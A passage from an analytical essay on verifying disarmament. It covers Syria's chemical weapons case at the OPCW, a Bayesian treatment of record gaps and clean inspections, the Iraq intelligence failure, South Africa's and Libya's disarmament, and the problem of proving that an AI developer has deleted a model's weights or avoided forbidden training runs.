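By then its members had loosened the condition. In November 2025 they allowed the Executive Council to restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made", and added that this set no precedent. The Council restored those rights by consensus on 9 July 2026.

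The members now considered whether the government was cooperating rather than whether the declaration was complete. That seems reasonable. The suspension punished a government that no longer existed, and if Syria had needed to resolve every issue first, it might have waited decades because Assad's officials had burned records. The decision also rewarded Syria for admitting to weapons, while Iraq never felt sure of getting such a reward.

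Lifting Syria's suspension reduced the OPCW's leverage somewhat, because members would have to agree on a new suspension if Syria's cooperation faded. The move could also mislead people who hear only that Syria is back in good standing, just as many were misled in 2014 when they heard that the declared chemicals were gone. In September the British delegate called the move "an important step, not the end of the task".

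### Russia's objections

Russia joined the consensus in July and praised Damascus for cooperating, but it accuses the OPCW's staff of dragging out the Syrian case for more than ten years to put pressure on Assad.

In The National's *Syria breaks with Assad era as it begins destroying chemical weapon materials* (2026), Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said he had "reasonable doubts" about findings attributed to the former government and asked for clear, verifiable evidence. He reminded the Council that armed groups had held much of Syria during the war and that Islamic State had used chemical agents.

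According to Katoub, Syrian teams working with OPCW inspectors located the munitions. The new government came to power by defeating Assad and gains from anything that incriminates him, so the OPCW ought to show where each item lay and who had handled it. As of September, it had published little of that detail.

Russia's theory is a weak explanation for the bombs, though. Islamic State did make mustard agent, but it had no air force and so no use for an M4000. Rebels could have captured bombs from the army, but that would not make Assad's declaration complete, as with the sarin of 2017. The documents found with the munitions may show which unit held them.

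Russia also objects to the quick destruction procedure, which it considers a dangerous precedent. It objects to the Breath of Freedom task force, a Syrian-led group of governments that helps find and destroy the remnants, because it believes the group has no authority to do so. The objection to quick destruction deserves some attention, because a later government could abuse a rule that lets a state destroy chemicals in a hurry. In Syria's case, inspectors must still verify the destruction, a step Iraq skipped in 1991.

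By the end of 2026 the more immediate threat to the search was a lack of money. In September the United States told the Council that a special fund for the Syrian missions covered the expected costs of 2026 and 2027. But the OPCW's ordinary budget was short by about a quarter, largely because the United States had not paid its dues. By October it had paid 20 per cent of the €17 million it owed for the year, according to an expert quoted in The Times of Israel. Dallafior told her staff that the pause in December would include deployments to Syria.

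## How far should a gap in the records or a clean inspection change one's mind?

Inspectors found gaps in the records of both Iraq and Syria, and few surprises at the sites each country had declared. Yet Iraq had given up its weapons and Syria had kept some. Neither a gap nor a clean inspection is enough by itself to show whether a country is hiding weapons, but each can change the probability that it is, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The probabilities below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

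### Bayes' rule

The claim to test is that a state has kept banned weapons. In its simplest form, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50 per cent means odds of 1, and 80 per cent means odds of 4 (80 ÷ 20). Dividing the odds by one more than the odds gives the probability again, so odds of 4 give 4 ÷ 5, or 80 per cent.

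The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence:

likelihood ratio = chance of this evidence if the state kept weapons ÷ chance of this evidence if it did not

A ratio above 1 makes hidden weapons more likely and a ratio below 1 makes them less likely. If the ratio is exactly 1, the evidence should not change one's mind, however striking it looks. The bottom half of the fraction is easy to overlook. A state with hidden weapons would almost certainly have gaps in its records, but a state without them might have the same gaps.

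### What a gap is worth

An outsider might start out thinking a state is equally likely to have kept its weapons or destroyed them. If the state kept them, there is a 95 per cent chance of a gap in its records. If it destroyed them in secret and burned the paperwork, the chance is 90 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06, so a gap raises the outsider's belief that the state kept its weapons from 50 per cent to only about 51.

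A gap is informative only where honest disarmament would have left records. If an honest state would have disarmed under supervision, with inspectors counting every shell, its account might have a gap only 10 per cent of the time. The ratio becomes 95 ÷ 10, or 9.5, and the same gap raises the belief to about 90 per cent.

From March 1992 everyone knew that Iraq had destroyed weapons without inspectors present, so the first calculation is closer to its case. The missing proof should have changed opinions very little. Someone who was 80 per cent sure that Iraq had weapons should have become 81 per cent sure. The Security Council could still blame Iraq for the gaps, since Iraq had caused them by breaking the rules, but that is a separate question from how strongly the gaps suggest that it still had weapons.

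Several weak clues can add up. If each of Iraq's four main gaps (the mustard shells, the air force bombs, VX and anthrax) had a likelihood ratio of 1.06 and the gaps were independent, together they would raise a 50 per cent belief to about 55 per cent. The gaps were not fully independent, though, because Iraq burned records from several programmes in the same summer.

The Syrian evidence varied much more in strength:

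| Evidence | Chance if Syria kept weapons | Chance if it kept none | 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proof that it converted 2,000 chemical bombs | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Traces of nerve agent at a plant it said it had never used | 60% | 30% | 67% |
| Sarin of the Syrian type, dropped from an aircraft | 10% | 0.1% | 99% |

Both numbers in the last row are low, because even a government that hides sarin will usually want to keep it hidden. The attack is still by far the strongest evidence, because it would be a hundred times less likely if Syria had given everything up than if it had kept some sarin.

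### What a clean inspection is worth

If a state would hide any weapons outside its declared sites, inspectors will find those sites clean whether or not it has hidden anything. The likelihood ratio of a clean inspection is then 1, so a 50 per cent belief that the state has hidden weapons stays at 50 per cent after any number of visits. The OPCW's visits in Syria in 2013 were of this kind.

Finding the other sites is the hard part. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that even the IAEA has no comprehensive, independent way of finding undeclared nuclear facilities, and that tips from intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable.

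Inspectors can learn more if they have a longer list of possible sites and pick some at random. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which proposes a way to detect nuclear warheads in orbit, observes that most verification regimes use some kind of random sampling. The chance that inspectors miss everything is:

chance of missing all = C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n)

Here N is the number of possible sites, k is the number that hold weapons, and n is the number that inspectors visit. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula gives the share of all possible selections of n sites that include no site with weapons.

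Syria had 26 declared sites and the OPCW had information on more than 100 others, so a round figure for N is 126. If 4 hold weapons and inspectors visit 26 at random, the formula simplifies to:

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ÷ (126 × 125 × 124 × 123) = 0.39

So inspectors would miss all four about 39 per cent of the time. If there were no weapons, they would always find nothing, assuming they raise no false alarms. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.39, and a 50 per cent belief that there are weapons falls to about 28 per cent.

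The result depends heavily on how many places hold weapons:

| Sites with weapons | Chance that 26 random visits miss them all | 50% belief falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 44% |
| 4 | 39% | 28% |
| 10 | 9% | 8% |

This assumes that inspectors always notice weapons at a site they visit, but at a large depot they might not. If they noticed the weapons only 80 per cent of the time, they would miss all four sites about 48 per cent of the time, and the belief would fall only to about 33 per cent. The Outer Space Treaty paper points out that inspections also matter because a potential violator has to consider the risk of discovery. A government that expects a 61 per cent chance of being caught may decide not to cheat.

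In Iraq, UNMOVIC also visited sites that intelligence agencies had named. An empty site is stronger evidence when somebody claimed to know that it held weapons. An analyst who was 90 per cent sure that Iraq had weapons might have given each tip only a one-in-five chance of leading to them, because tips go out of date. If the weapons existed, ten independent tips would all fail about 11 per cent of the time. Ten empty sites should therefore have reduced the analyst's belief from 90 per cent to about 49 per cent.

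If all ten tips came from one informant, the visits would mainly test his reliability. Suppose analysts think he is 80 per cent likely to be reliable, that half of a reliable informant's tips lead to something, and that an unreliable informant's never do. After five empty sites, they should put the chance that he is reliable at about 11 per cent, but weapons might still exist somewhere he had never heard of.

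### How analysts read Iraq's behaviour

The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure for the US government, argues in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that analysts reached the wrong conclusion mainly because it was so plausible. Saddam had used chemical weapons before, and he had money, skilled technicians and good reasons to want more. He also had no other obvious motive for obstructing inspectors. Countries with different secret information reached the same general conclusion.

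Such background beliefs are legitimate. Bayes' rule requires a starting probability, and the same evidence should lead to different conclusions about different countries. Powell played the Security Council intercepted Iraqi orders to remove all traces of banned weapons. Jervis writes that if the orders had come from Canada, analysts would have read them very differently, and with good reason. Suppose such orders are three times as likely in a country that has banned weapons as in one that doesn't. They would then raise an analyst's estimate of the chance that Iraq had such weapons from 80 to 92 per cent, but the estimate for Canada only from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent.

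The analysts mistakenly counted the same belief twice. They read ambiguous evidence as a sign of weapons because they already expected weapons, then treated that reading as independent support for their expectation. Iraq bought equipment through front companies, which looked like a sign of secret weapons work, but it also used them to buy legitimate goods. It bought aluminium tubes through intermediaries, but Security Council resolutions barred it from importing them even for ordinary rockets. In both cases the likelihood ratio was closer to 1 than analysts thought.

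Analysts made a similar mistake about obstruction. If a disarmed state would obstruct inspectors only 10 per cent of the time, and an armed one 90 per cent, then obstruction should raise a 50 per cent belief that the state is armed to 90 per cent. But Iraqi officials had other reasons to obstruct inspectors, including fear of spies and of punishment for past lies. If a disarmed Iraq would have obstructed them 70 per cent of the time, the belief should have risen only to 56 per cent. Jervis adds that Saddam's behaviour was almost suicidal whether or not he had weapons, because it made an American invasion nearly certain. He thinks analysts might have begun to doubt their explanation if they had noticed how odd this was.

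Iraqi scientists didn't account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near a palace and feared Saddam's anger. Hardly anyone would have believed this explanation, as Jervis points out. In *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), he notes that Israeli intelligence did appoint a team to argue against the accepted view, but found its arguments unpersuasive. Under Bayes' rule, a possibility that starts at zero probability stays there whatever the evidence. The US agencies came close to starting at zero when they failed to consider that Iraq might have ended its programmes.

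Analysts also overlooked the absence of evidence they should have expected to see. If Iraq had restarted its centrifuge programme, it should have been trying to buy other parts as well as tubes, but there was little sign of that. Agents questioned Iraqi scientists around the world and learned very little. CIA officers were unlikely to ask their sources what they had not seen, and Jervis doubts that the answers would have reached the analysts anyway.

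Instead, they often took the lack of evidence as proof that Iraq was hiding its weapons well. One CIA memo about biological weapons plants, which Jervis quotes, said that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* recounts a similar argument from 1942, when Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous sign of all.

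The memo confused the chance that Iraq had well-hidden weapons with the chance that it had any weapons at all. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that Iraq has no weapons, a 25 per cent chance that it has hidden them badly and a 25 per cent chance that it has hidden them well. A search that would certainly have found badly hidden weapons then finds nothing. The memo was right that well-hidden weapons become more likely, as their chance rises from 25 to 33 per cent. But the total chance that Iraq has weapons falls from 50 to 33 per cent. An empty search can never make hidden weapons more likely overall, because a state without weapons would produce an empty search at least as often as a state with them.

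Once UNMOVIC's results came in, the agencies should have lowered their estimates. According to Global Policy Forum, the Butler review was surprised that neither policy-makers nor the intelligence agencies re-evaluated the intelligence in early 2003. They had some excuse, since inspectors had time to follow up only about half of Britain's leads, and analysts may have thought the inspectors had visited the wrong places. In *The mother of all post-mortems* (2017), Jervis conjectures that by the end of 2002 American intelligence officers had realised that war was coming whatever they said, and had stopped doing serious work on the question.

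Bruce Blair, the president of a defence research centre, was more forgiving. Outside the Beltway's *The Logic of Intelligence Failure* quotes his argument, based on Bayes' rule, that a strong presumption of Iraq's guilt was reasonable and that correcting a mistaken belief typically takes ten or twenty reviews. The number depends on the strength of the evidence. An analyst who is 95 per cent sure of guilt needs 14 clean results to fall below 50 per cent if each multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.8, but only four if each multiplies them by 0.39. People also tend to revise their beliefs too slowly. The CIA's *Theorem for Prediction* describes University of Michigan experiments in which students who received inconclusive evidence changed their odds by less than the rule justified.

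Jervis thinks that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have changed their conclusion. He writes that the evidence was good enough to find against Saddam in a civil suit, but not to convict him in a criminal trial. That seems a fair judgement on the estimate of October 2002, before the inspectors returned. It is harder to accept for March 2003, when even someone who had started out 90 per cent sure of the agencies' conclusion might reasonably have been only about 50 per cent sure.

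### How likely is likely enough?

A reader commenting on Econlib (2015) asked what argument could make invading Iraq worthwhile if Saddam was certainly pursuing banned weapons, but not if the chance was 60 or 70 per cent. There is such an argument, and it depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Let p be the probability that the state has kept weapons. A government that acts risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. If it does nothing, it risks false reassurance, with an expected cost of p × the cost of false reassurance. Acting is better when the second figure is larger, which means when:

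p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of false reassurance)

If a needless war would be four times as bad as leaving a real programme alone, the threshold for invading is 4 ÷ 5, or 80 per cent. A 70 per cent probability that the programme exists would then not justify an invasion, but certainty would. Jervis's legal comparison works the same way. In a civil suit, the two mistakes are about equally bad, so the threshold is about 50 per cent. Criminal courts set a much higher one because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one.

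The simpler rule given earlier for Debs and Monteiro's theory is a special case of this one, in which the harm from false reassurance equals the harm from a successful programme minus the harm from the war.

Fear of a catastrophe lowers the threshold. In the next table a false alarm costs 10 units, the outsider starts at 50 per cent, and four of 126 sites hold weapons if the state is cheating:

| Cost of false reassurance | Act if the probability is above | Clean random visits needed to fall below that |
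|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1 |
| 90 | 10% | 53 |
| 990 | 1% | 86 |

After 26 clean visits, the probability is about 28 per cent. A government in the first row would leave the state alone, but those in the other two would still act, even though all three had learned the same thing from the inspections. According to Jervis, American and British leaders were less willing to accept such risks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The probability never reaches zero, so a leader who imagines a large enough disaster can justify almost any war.

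How much suspicion is needed also depends on the action it would justify. Invading a country over a false alarm does great harm, but a few more months of inspections do little, so even a small suspicion is enough to justify them. In March 2003, a government that put the chance of Iraqi weapons at 30 per cent could consistently have opposed the war and insisted that inspections continue. In 2014, governments likewise didn't need proof that Syria was cheating to keep pressing it about its declaration.

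Setting a stricter test does not escape the trade-off. Imagine 100 states that have disarmed and 100 that have secretly kept weapons, all with some material unaccounted for:

| Largest remainder that inspectors accept | Honest states wrongly accused | Cheating states wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tonnes | 60 | 5 |
| 10 tonnes | 30 | 20 |
| 15 tonnes | 10 | 50 |
| 10 tonnes, after supervised destruction | 5 | 5 |

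Both errors fall only in the last row. Supervised destruction leaves honest states with much smaller gaps, and supplier records or better sampling could expose more cheats.

### Guessed inputs and chosen hiding places

Every input to these calculations is somebody's judgement. The CIA's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* warns that analysts can't reduce a full intelligence estimate to the odds on one hypothesis, although it thinks the method could help with warnings of attack. The starting belief matters a good deal:

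| Starting belief | After a gap, if honest disarmament was secret | After a gap, if it was supervised | After 26 clean random visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 70% | 9% |
| 50% | 51% | 90% | 28% |
| 80% | 81% | 97% | 61% |

Two governments with very different initial beliefs about whether a state has weapons can still agree on the likelihood ratio, and so on which evidence would be worth collecting. They may end up disagreeing about whether the state has weapons, but they can see that the disagreement comes from their initial beliefs.

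A more serious weakness of the sampling formula is that it assumes weapons are equally likely to be at any site, when a cheater chooses where to hide them. If a government knows that inspectors will start with the declared sites, it can hide weapons at the others. If it has a few hours' warning, it can load them onto trucks. It can also put everything in one place that inspectors can't reach, such as a base near a front line. Even a hundred clean visits elsewhere would then be almost no evidence that the weapons were gone.

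Inspectors can make this harder by choosing sites unpredictably and arriving without notice. A cheater that keeps all its weapons at one of the 126 sites has a 79 per cent chance of escaping 26 random visits, compared with 39 per cent if it spreads them across four. But concentrating them is also risky, because a single successful visit would expose the whole stockpile.

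## Has any state shown convincingly that it had disarmed?

South Africa came closest. In the early 1990s it took six nuclear bombs apart in secret and told the world only afterwards, yet inspectors accepted most of its account within months. Iraq had also destroyed weapons in secret, so secrecy alone can't explain why so few people believed Iraq. Libya gave up its weapons programmes much more openly from December 2003 and was rewarded, but it had left some chemical munitions out of its declaration.

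### Six bombs and a late announcement

According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), South Africa began secret research on nuclear explosives in 1971, at first for mining, and turned to weapons in 1974. It finished its first bomb in 1979. By November 1989, when the government stopped production, it had six bombs and the uranium core of a seventh. The bombs used a simple design that fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another.

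In February 1990 the president, F. W. de Klerk, ordered the bombs dismantled. Armscor, the state arms company, melted down the uranium and by September 1991 had returned it all to the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had produced it. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and IAEA inspections under the treaty began that November.

South Africa declared its enriched uranium but not the bombs it had built. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, points out that the country did not have to explain where the uranium came from, because it had built the bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who took part in the inspections of South Africa, Iraq and Libya, says that outside observers correctly guessed from the large stock of enriched uranium that there had been a weapons programme.

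On 17 March 1993 de Klerk ordered his staff to destroy the programme's documents. They finished on 23 March, and the next day he told parliament about the bombs. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the Atomic Energy Corporation, said the government had feared an earlier admission would bring confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

### How the IAEA tested the uranium account

To hide a bomb, South Africa would have had to make more highly enriched uranium than it declared. It produced highly enriched uranium at only one pilot plant, between 1978 and 1989, so inspectors could test the declaration by working out how much that plant had made.

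Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs. An enrichment plant concentrates it in a small amount of product and leaves behind a large amount of depleted uranium. The material balance is:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses

When inspectors first did this calculation, the figures did not balance. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported an "apparent discrepancy" and suggested a mundane explanation. The plant's operators had measured the enriched uranium properly, but had no formal system for checking their measurements of the depleted uranium, which they considered nearly worthless. If operators misjudge the uranium-235 content of 100 tonnes of depleted uranium by only 0.05 percentage points, the account will be wrong by 50 kilograms of uranium-235, about enough for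 one crude bomb.

The inspectors resolved most of the discrepancy with old records. The rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many of its records went back to the mid-1970s. Inspectors examined thousands of them, including registers of what went into and came out of the plant, shutdown logs, and figures for electricity consumption since 1980. They looked most closely at periods when production had fluctuated. Technical reports from the plant also described chemical losses peculiar to its process.

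The inspectors then calculated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made while it was running, and the result was consistent with the declared amount. UNSCOM had tried a similar calculation for Iraq's anthrax, but could only estimate what the fermenters might have produced at full capacity. In South Africa, inspectors had operating records, so their estimate was closer to actual production. To hide a bomb's worth of uranium, South African officials would have had to forge several sets of records covering more than a decade and make them all agree.

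Inspectors also checked the bombs themselves, as far as they could:

- They compared Armscor's records of the uranium it had received and returned with those of the Atomic Energy Corporation.
- They compared the logbooks from the building of the bombs with handwritten lists of dismantled parts, and checked the identification numbers on parts that had survived.
- They interviewed the programme's senior staff.
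- They visited every place they asked to see, including some that South Africa had not listed.

In July 1993, inspectors watched workers fill two shafts in the Kalahari desert with sand and reinforced concrete. South Africa had dug the shafts in the 1970s for nuclear tests.

### "Reasonable to conclude"

The IAEA worded its findings cautiously. In September 1993 the agency wrote that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the pilot plant could have produced about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared. It had "found no indication" that any sensitive weapon components remained usable. A discrepancy at a second, larger enrichment plant was unresolved, though that plant was designed to make uranium unsuitable for bombs. South Africa had no records of how much natural and depleted uranium the weapons programme had used, or of how staff had taken apart the first bomb. According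 to Kelley, the agency did not formally conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

This caution also had an awkward precedent. A year earlier, before de Klerk's announcement, the IAEA had reported "no evidence" that South Africa's lists of nuclear material and facilities were incomplete. Acting on a tip, its inspectors had visited Vastrap, the Kalahari site with the test shafts. They saw a metal building, which they were told was an air force store and workshop, took samples, and found no evidence of nuclear testing. That finding was correct, because South Africa had never tested a bomb there, but the inspectors did not learn that the site had been built for nuclear tests.

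South Africa's success was also limited to its nuclear programme. It had chemical and biological weapons programmes too, but international inspectors did not verify that those had ended, according to *Lessons Learned from the Dismantlement of South Africa's Biological, Chemical, and Nuclear Weapons Programs*.

### Why inspectors believed South Africa and not Iraq

The type of weapon explains part of the difference. Inspectors had also resolved nearly all their questions about Iraq's nuclear programme by 1998, and the gaps that helped lead to the war were mostly chemical and biological. South Africa also still had its uranium, which inspectors could weigh and analyse, whereas Iraq said it had poured its anthrax into the ground.

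The two countries also destroyed different records. South Africa got rid of most documents about how its bombs worked but kept those showing how much uranium it had made and where that uranium had gone. Iraq said it had destroyed most of its records of secretly destroying weapons. A state can therefore destroy many records and still be believed, if it keeps the ones inspectors need for the material balance.

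The IAEA team even recommended that South Africa destroy its remaining design information, and its archive records after three months, so that no one else could use them. Kelley now lists destroying evidence too early first among the mistakes future inspectors should avoid. He adds that in the late 1990s the IAEA lost its own field records from South Africa, and that it shredded some of them when they turned up in 2008. Anyone who wanted to check the 1993 findings today would have trouble repeating the inspectors' work.

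South Africa gave the IAEA a standing invitation to visit any site connected with the old programme, but it did not let inspectors investigate its foreign suppliers or its delivery systems, such as missiles. Kelley thinks these limits were reasonable and did not hinder the inspectors. Iraq could not have negotiated similar limits, because the Security Council had ordered it to disclose everything.

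The political situation was also much easier. South Africa could admit to the bombs without admitting to breaking the treaty, so it largely escaped the cheater's dilemma. De Klerk was already negotiating an end to apartheid, the system of white minority rule that had led to sanctions, and no government involved in the inspections was set on overthrowing him. Kelley considers the disarmament voluntary, whereas Pauly counts South Africa among his cases of coercion. If foreign pressure did play a part, South Africa at least had a believable way to end it.

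Nelson Mandela's government took over in 1994 and had little reason to protect the apartheid government's secrets. No hidden bomb has been found since, which supports South Africa's original account of its disarmament. But the handover was orderly and many officials kept their jobs, so nobody searched the country as the Iraq Survey Group searched Iraq.

South Africa's records and surviving uranium made it possible to check its claim that it had disarmed. Other governments were willing to overlook the remaining questions, probably for political reasons.

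### Libya's missing munitions

In October 2003 Britain and other countries intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts for enriching uranium on its way to Libya. That December Muammar Gaddafi's government announced it was giving up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The seizure may have made it easier to confess; Iraq too had tended to admit what inspectors already knew. But Libya also handed over drawings for a nuclear bomb that, according to Kelley, Western intelligence agencies had not known it had.

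The check on Libya's nuclear weapons work was small. Kelley and a French colleague spent about 30 person-days in the field and saw some 20 facilities, all within about 100 kilometres of Tripoli. No government briefed them on where else to look. Libya allowed almost all their visits but refused to hand over official documents, apparently because they would have exposed corruption. Libya soon stopped cooperating once the United States and Britain were satisfied and sanctions had ended.

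Libya also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. When it submitted its chemical declaration in March 2004, the OPCW's head, Rogelio Pfirter, said "It's a great day" (OODA Loop, 2004). Libya declared 24.7 tonnes of mustard agent in bulk (Horner, *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent*). It also declared several thousand empty bombs, which it destroyed that month. It had destroyed just over half the mustard agent by February 2011, when the equipment broke down as the uprising against Gaddafi began.

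Rebels overthrew and killed Gaddafi that year with the help of NATO air strikes. On 1 November the new authorities told the OPCW they had found more chemical weapons. NTI's *Libya Chemical Overview* says Gaddafi had hidden them at two sites. The Libya Herald's *Libya destroys all useable chemical weapons* (2014) lists 517 artillery shells, eight bombs and 45 plastic tubes of mustard among the last items destroyed, many of them previously undeclared.

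Accounts disagreed about whether the undeclared shells were loaded. In CBS News' *Qaddafi had undeclared chemical weapon stockpile*, from January 2012, an OPCW spokesman said they were not. Two years later, the OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons* (2014) described the newly declared munitions as loaded with mustard. The later account is probably more reliable, because crews had destroyed the munitions by then.

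The new declarations raised Libya's total to 26.3 tonnes of mustard, so the original list had included about 94 per cent by weight. The omission was serious despite its small weight, because Libya had declared bulk mustard and empty bombs but left out the munitions already filled with it. As in Syria, tonnage was a poor measure of how far the government had disarmed.

The OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2011* (2012) says that inspectors returned to Libya in November 2011, after the civil war, and found the remaining declared mustard still accounted for. They had confirmed that what Libya declared was accurate, but they learned that the declaration was incomplete only when a new government told them. In Syria, the outstanding issues had at least given some warning.

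Nobody has shown why Libya omitted the munitions. Officials may have hidden them, or the army may have lost track of a few hundred shells, as Iraq claimed to have done. Either way, Libya's cooperation was weak evidence that its list was complete.

### What other governments may learn from Gaddafi's fall

Kelley disputes the many media reports that treat Gaddafi's death as proof that cooperating with inspectors does not work. He says Libya had no real nuclear weapons programme to give up, only documents it had no means of using. Libya did have centrifuge parts, but Kelley says the whole effort was failing. It is far from clear that the effort would have produced a bomb by 2011.

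When Gaddafi fell, Libya still had more than 11 tonnes of declared mustard agent as well as the undeclared munitions, but these weapons did not stop NATO from intervening. A finished nuclear bomb might have, but he would have had to complete one while Britain and the United States were watching his suppliers.

Sanctions on Libya ended as promised, and it could sell its oil again. The same Western governments then helped to overthrow Gaddafi over his treatment of the uprising. Even if the intervention was unrelated to the disarmament deal, another ruler who is asked to disarm could reasonably conclude that a promise made about weapons will not protect him in a later quarrel about something else. This form of Pauly's assurance dilemma is hard to fix because few governments would promise never to intervene against a ruler whatever he did to his own people.

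It is hard to tell how much Libya's example has changed other governments' decisions, because a government that never meant to disarm has good reason to cite Gaddafi's fate as an excuse.

### Four states compared

| | Destruction witnessed | Records kept | Access open | Compliance rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **South Africa** (nuclear) | Mostly not | Yes for uranium, mostly not for weapon designs | Yes, with two agreed limits | Yes; it returned to normal inspections and kept its enriched uranium |
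| **Iraq** | Only for what it surrendered | Many destroyed or withheld | Often restricted before 1998, largely open from November 2002 | No |
| **Libya** | Yes, for what it declared | Few shown to inspectors | Yes, until sanctions ended | Yes, until 2011 |
| **Syria** under Assad | Yes, for most of what it declared | Few that inspectors could rely on | At most declared sites, but restricted elsewhere | Partly; the threat of air strikes receded |

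Of the four states, only South Africa both kept good production records and gave inspectors lasting access. Inspectors saw much more of the weapons destruction in Libya and Syria than in South Africa, yet Libya's and Syria's declarations were incomplete, so witnessed destruction does not distinguish honest declarations from incomplete ones. Rewards do not either, since Libya received them and still had undeclared munitions.

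Four cases are too few to establish which condition mattered most. Even if each condition were simply met or unmet, the conditions could combine in sixteen ways, and four states can show at most four of those. The states also differed in ways the table leaves out, including the type of weapon, whether the country was at war and whether it had broken a treaty. Outsiders didn't learn how much Iraq, Libya and Syria had kept until their governments fell, so another state that has hidden weapons may still be counted as a success if its government has survived.

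## Could a country or company prove that it had given up an AI capability?

Suppose an AI company had trained a model that could break into computer networks without human help, then promised to give it up. Like Iraq, it would have to show that something did not exist. Even an honest company could prove very little with today's tools. It could prove more if it had started keeping the right records before making the promise, but it would still struggle to show that nobody had kept a copy.

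### What there is to give up

Developers train a model by using chips to process huge amounts of data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Shavit (2023) pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that people can copy weights undetectably and run the model on much more ordinary hardware than training required.

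Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, often for months. Inspectors can count chips, but a company may need the same ones for permitted work. Its staff also know how to train models, and nobody can delete that knowledge. UNMOVIC similarly worried that Iraq could make new anthrax even if it had destroyed its old stock.

A developer that gives up a capability is promising to destroy the weights and not to train a similar model. Inspectors have a fair chance of detecting new training because it takes so much equipment. But a hidden copy of the old weights leaves hardly any trace until someone uses it.

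### Watching a deletion

An inspector can watch a company erase a file. To check that it is the right file, the inspector can compare its hash with that of the model the company has been using. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

An inspector who confirms that a model's weights were deleted knows that one copy is gone, but others may remain on a backup server, on an engineer's drive or in another country. When Iraq blew up a missile, inspectors could subtract it from the number the supplier had delivered. Inspectors have no such total for weights, because copying them uses up no materials and requires no supplier.

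*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions a possible way round this. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only chips with special security features could read them. If it did so from the start, destroying the keys should make every copy useless. But a single unencrypted copy would defeat the scheme, so a developer that added encryption later would still have to prove that no earlier copy survived.

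A developer might prefer to keep a model and remove one dangerous skill. In "machine unlearning", researchers try to change a model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain training data. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) lists six questions that evaluators must keep separate when they judge unlearning. They include whether the released model still shows signs of the data, whether the change affected only that data, and whether the model still works well otherwise. A model may seem to have forgotten something only because the procedure damaged it generally.

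Some tests need the model from both before and after the change. A regulator might have both versions, but an ordinary user has only the new one. A close check therefore requires someone to keep a copy of the model that the developer is supposed to be giving up. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) adds that outside checkers generally have no comparison model trained without the data, and that checks can become fragile when the developer adapts to them. Both papers concern forgetting data, which is not quite the same as losing a skill, since a model might have learned the skill from several sources.

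### Shavit's training records

Shavit, then at Harvard University, proposed a way to show that a developer had not carried out a forbidden training run. The developer would prove which runs its chips had carried out, leaving no room for a hidden one. The system would work like this:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer stores the copy, and the software records its fingerprint.
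2. For every run, the developer keeps a transcript, consisting of the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the recorded fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer supplies a transcript that would have produced those weights. Inspectors test whether it is genuine.
5. Inspectors check whether the run described in the transcript broke the rules.

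The chips record at random moments because a cheat who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before a recording. To test the transcripts, inspectors would repeat selected segments of the training runs, since repeating every run in full would take as much computing as the original training. Shavit thought it plausible that this would reliably detect a false transcript, but had not proved it.

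If inspections take place monthly and a forbidden run lasts a month, his formula for the number of chips to inspect reduces to:

chips to inspect = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − share × q)

Here p is the inspectors' target probability of catching the run, "share" is the proportion of the developer's chips used in it, and q is the chance that a chip used in the run recorded at least one fingerprint. If chips record once every ten days on average, q is about 95 per cent. Inspectors would then need to check about 240 chips to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run that used 1 per cent of the chips, or about 2,400 if it used only 0.1 per cent.

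Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors could detect very large training runs anywhere in a world with ten million such chips. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The developer would have to let inspectors handle its chips and check its transcripts, though Shavit wanted them to do this without seeing its data or weights directly. His design left some problems unsolved. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Inspectors also have no simple way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. The system could show only that the monitored chips had not done any large, forbidden training.

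### What researchers have added since 2023

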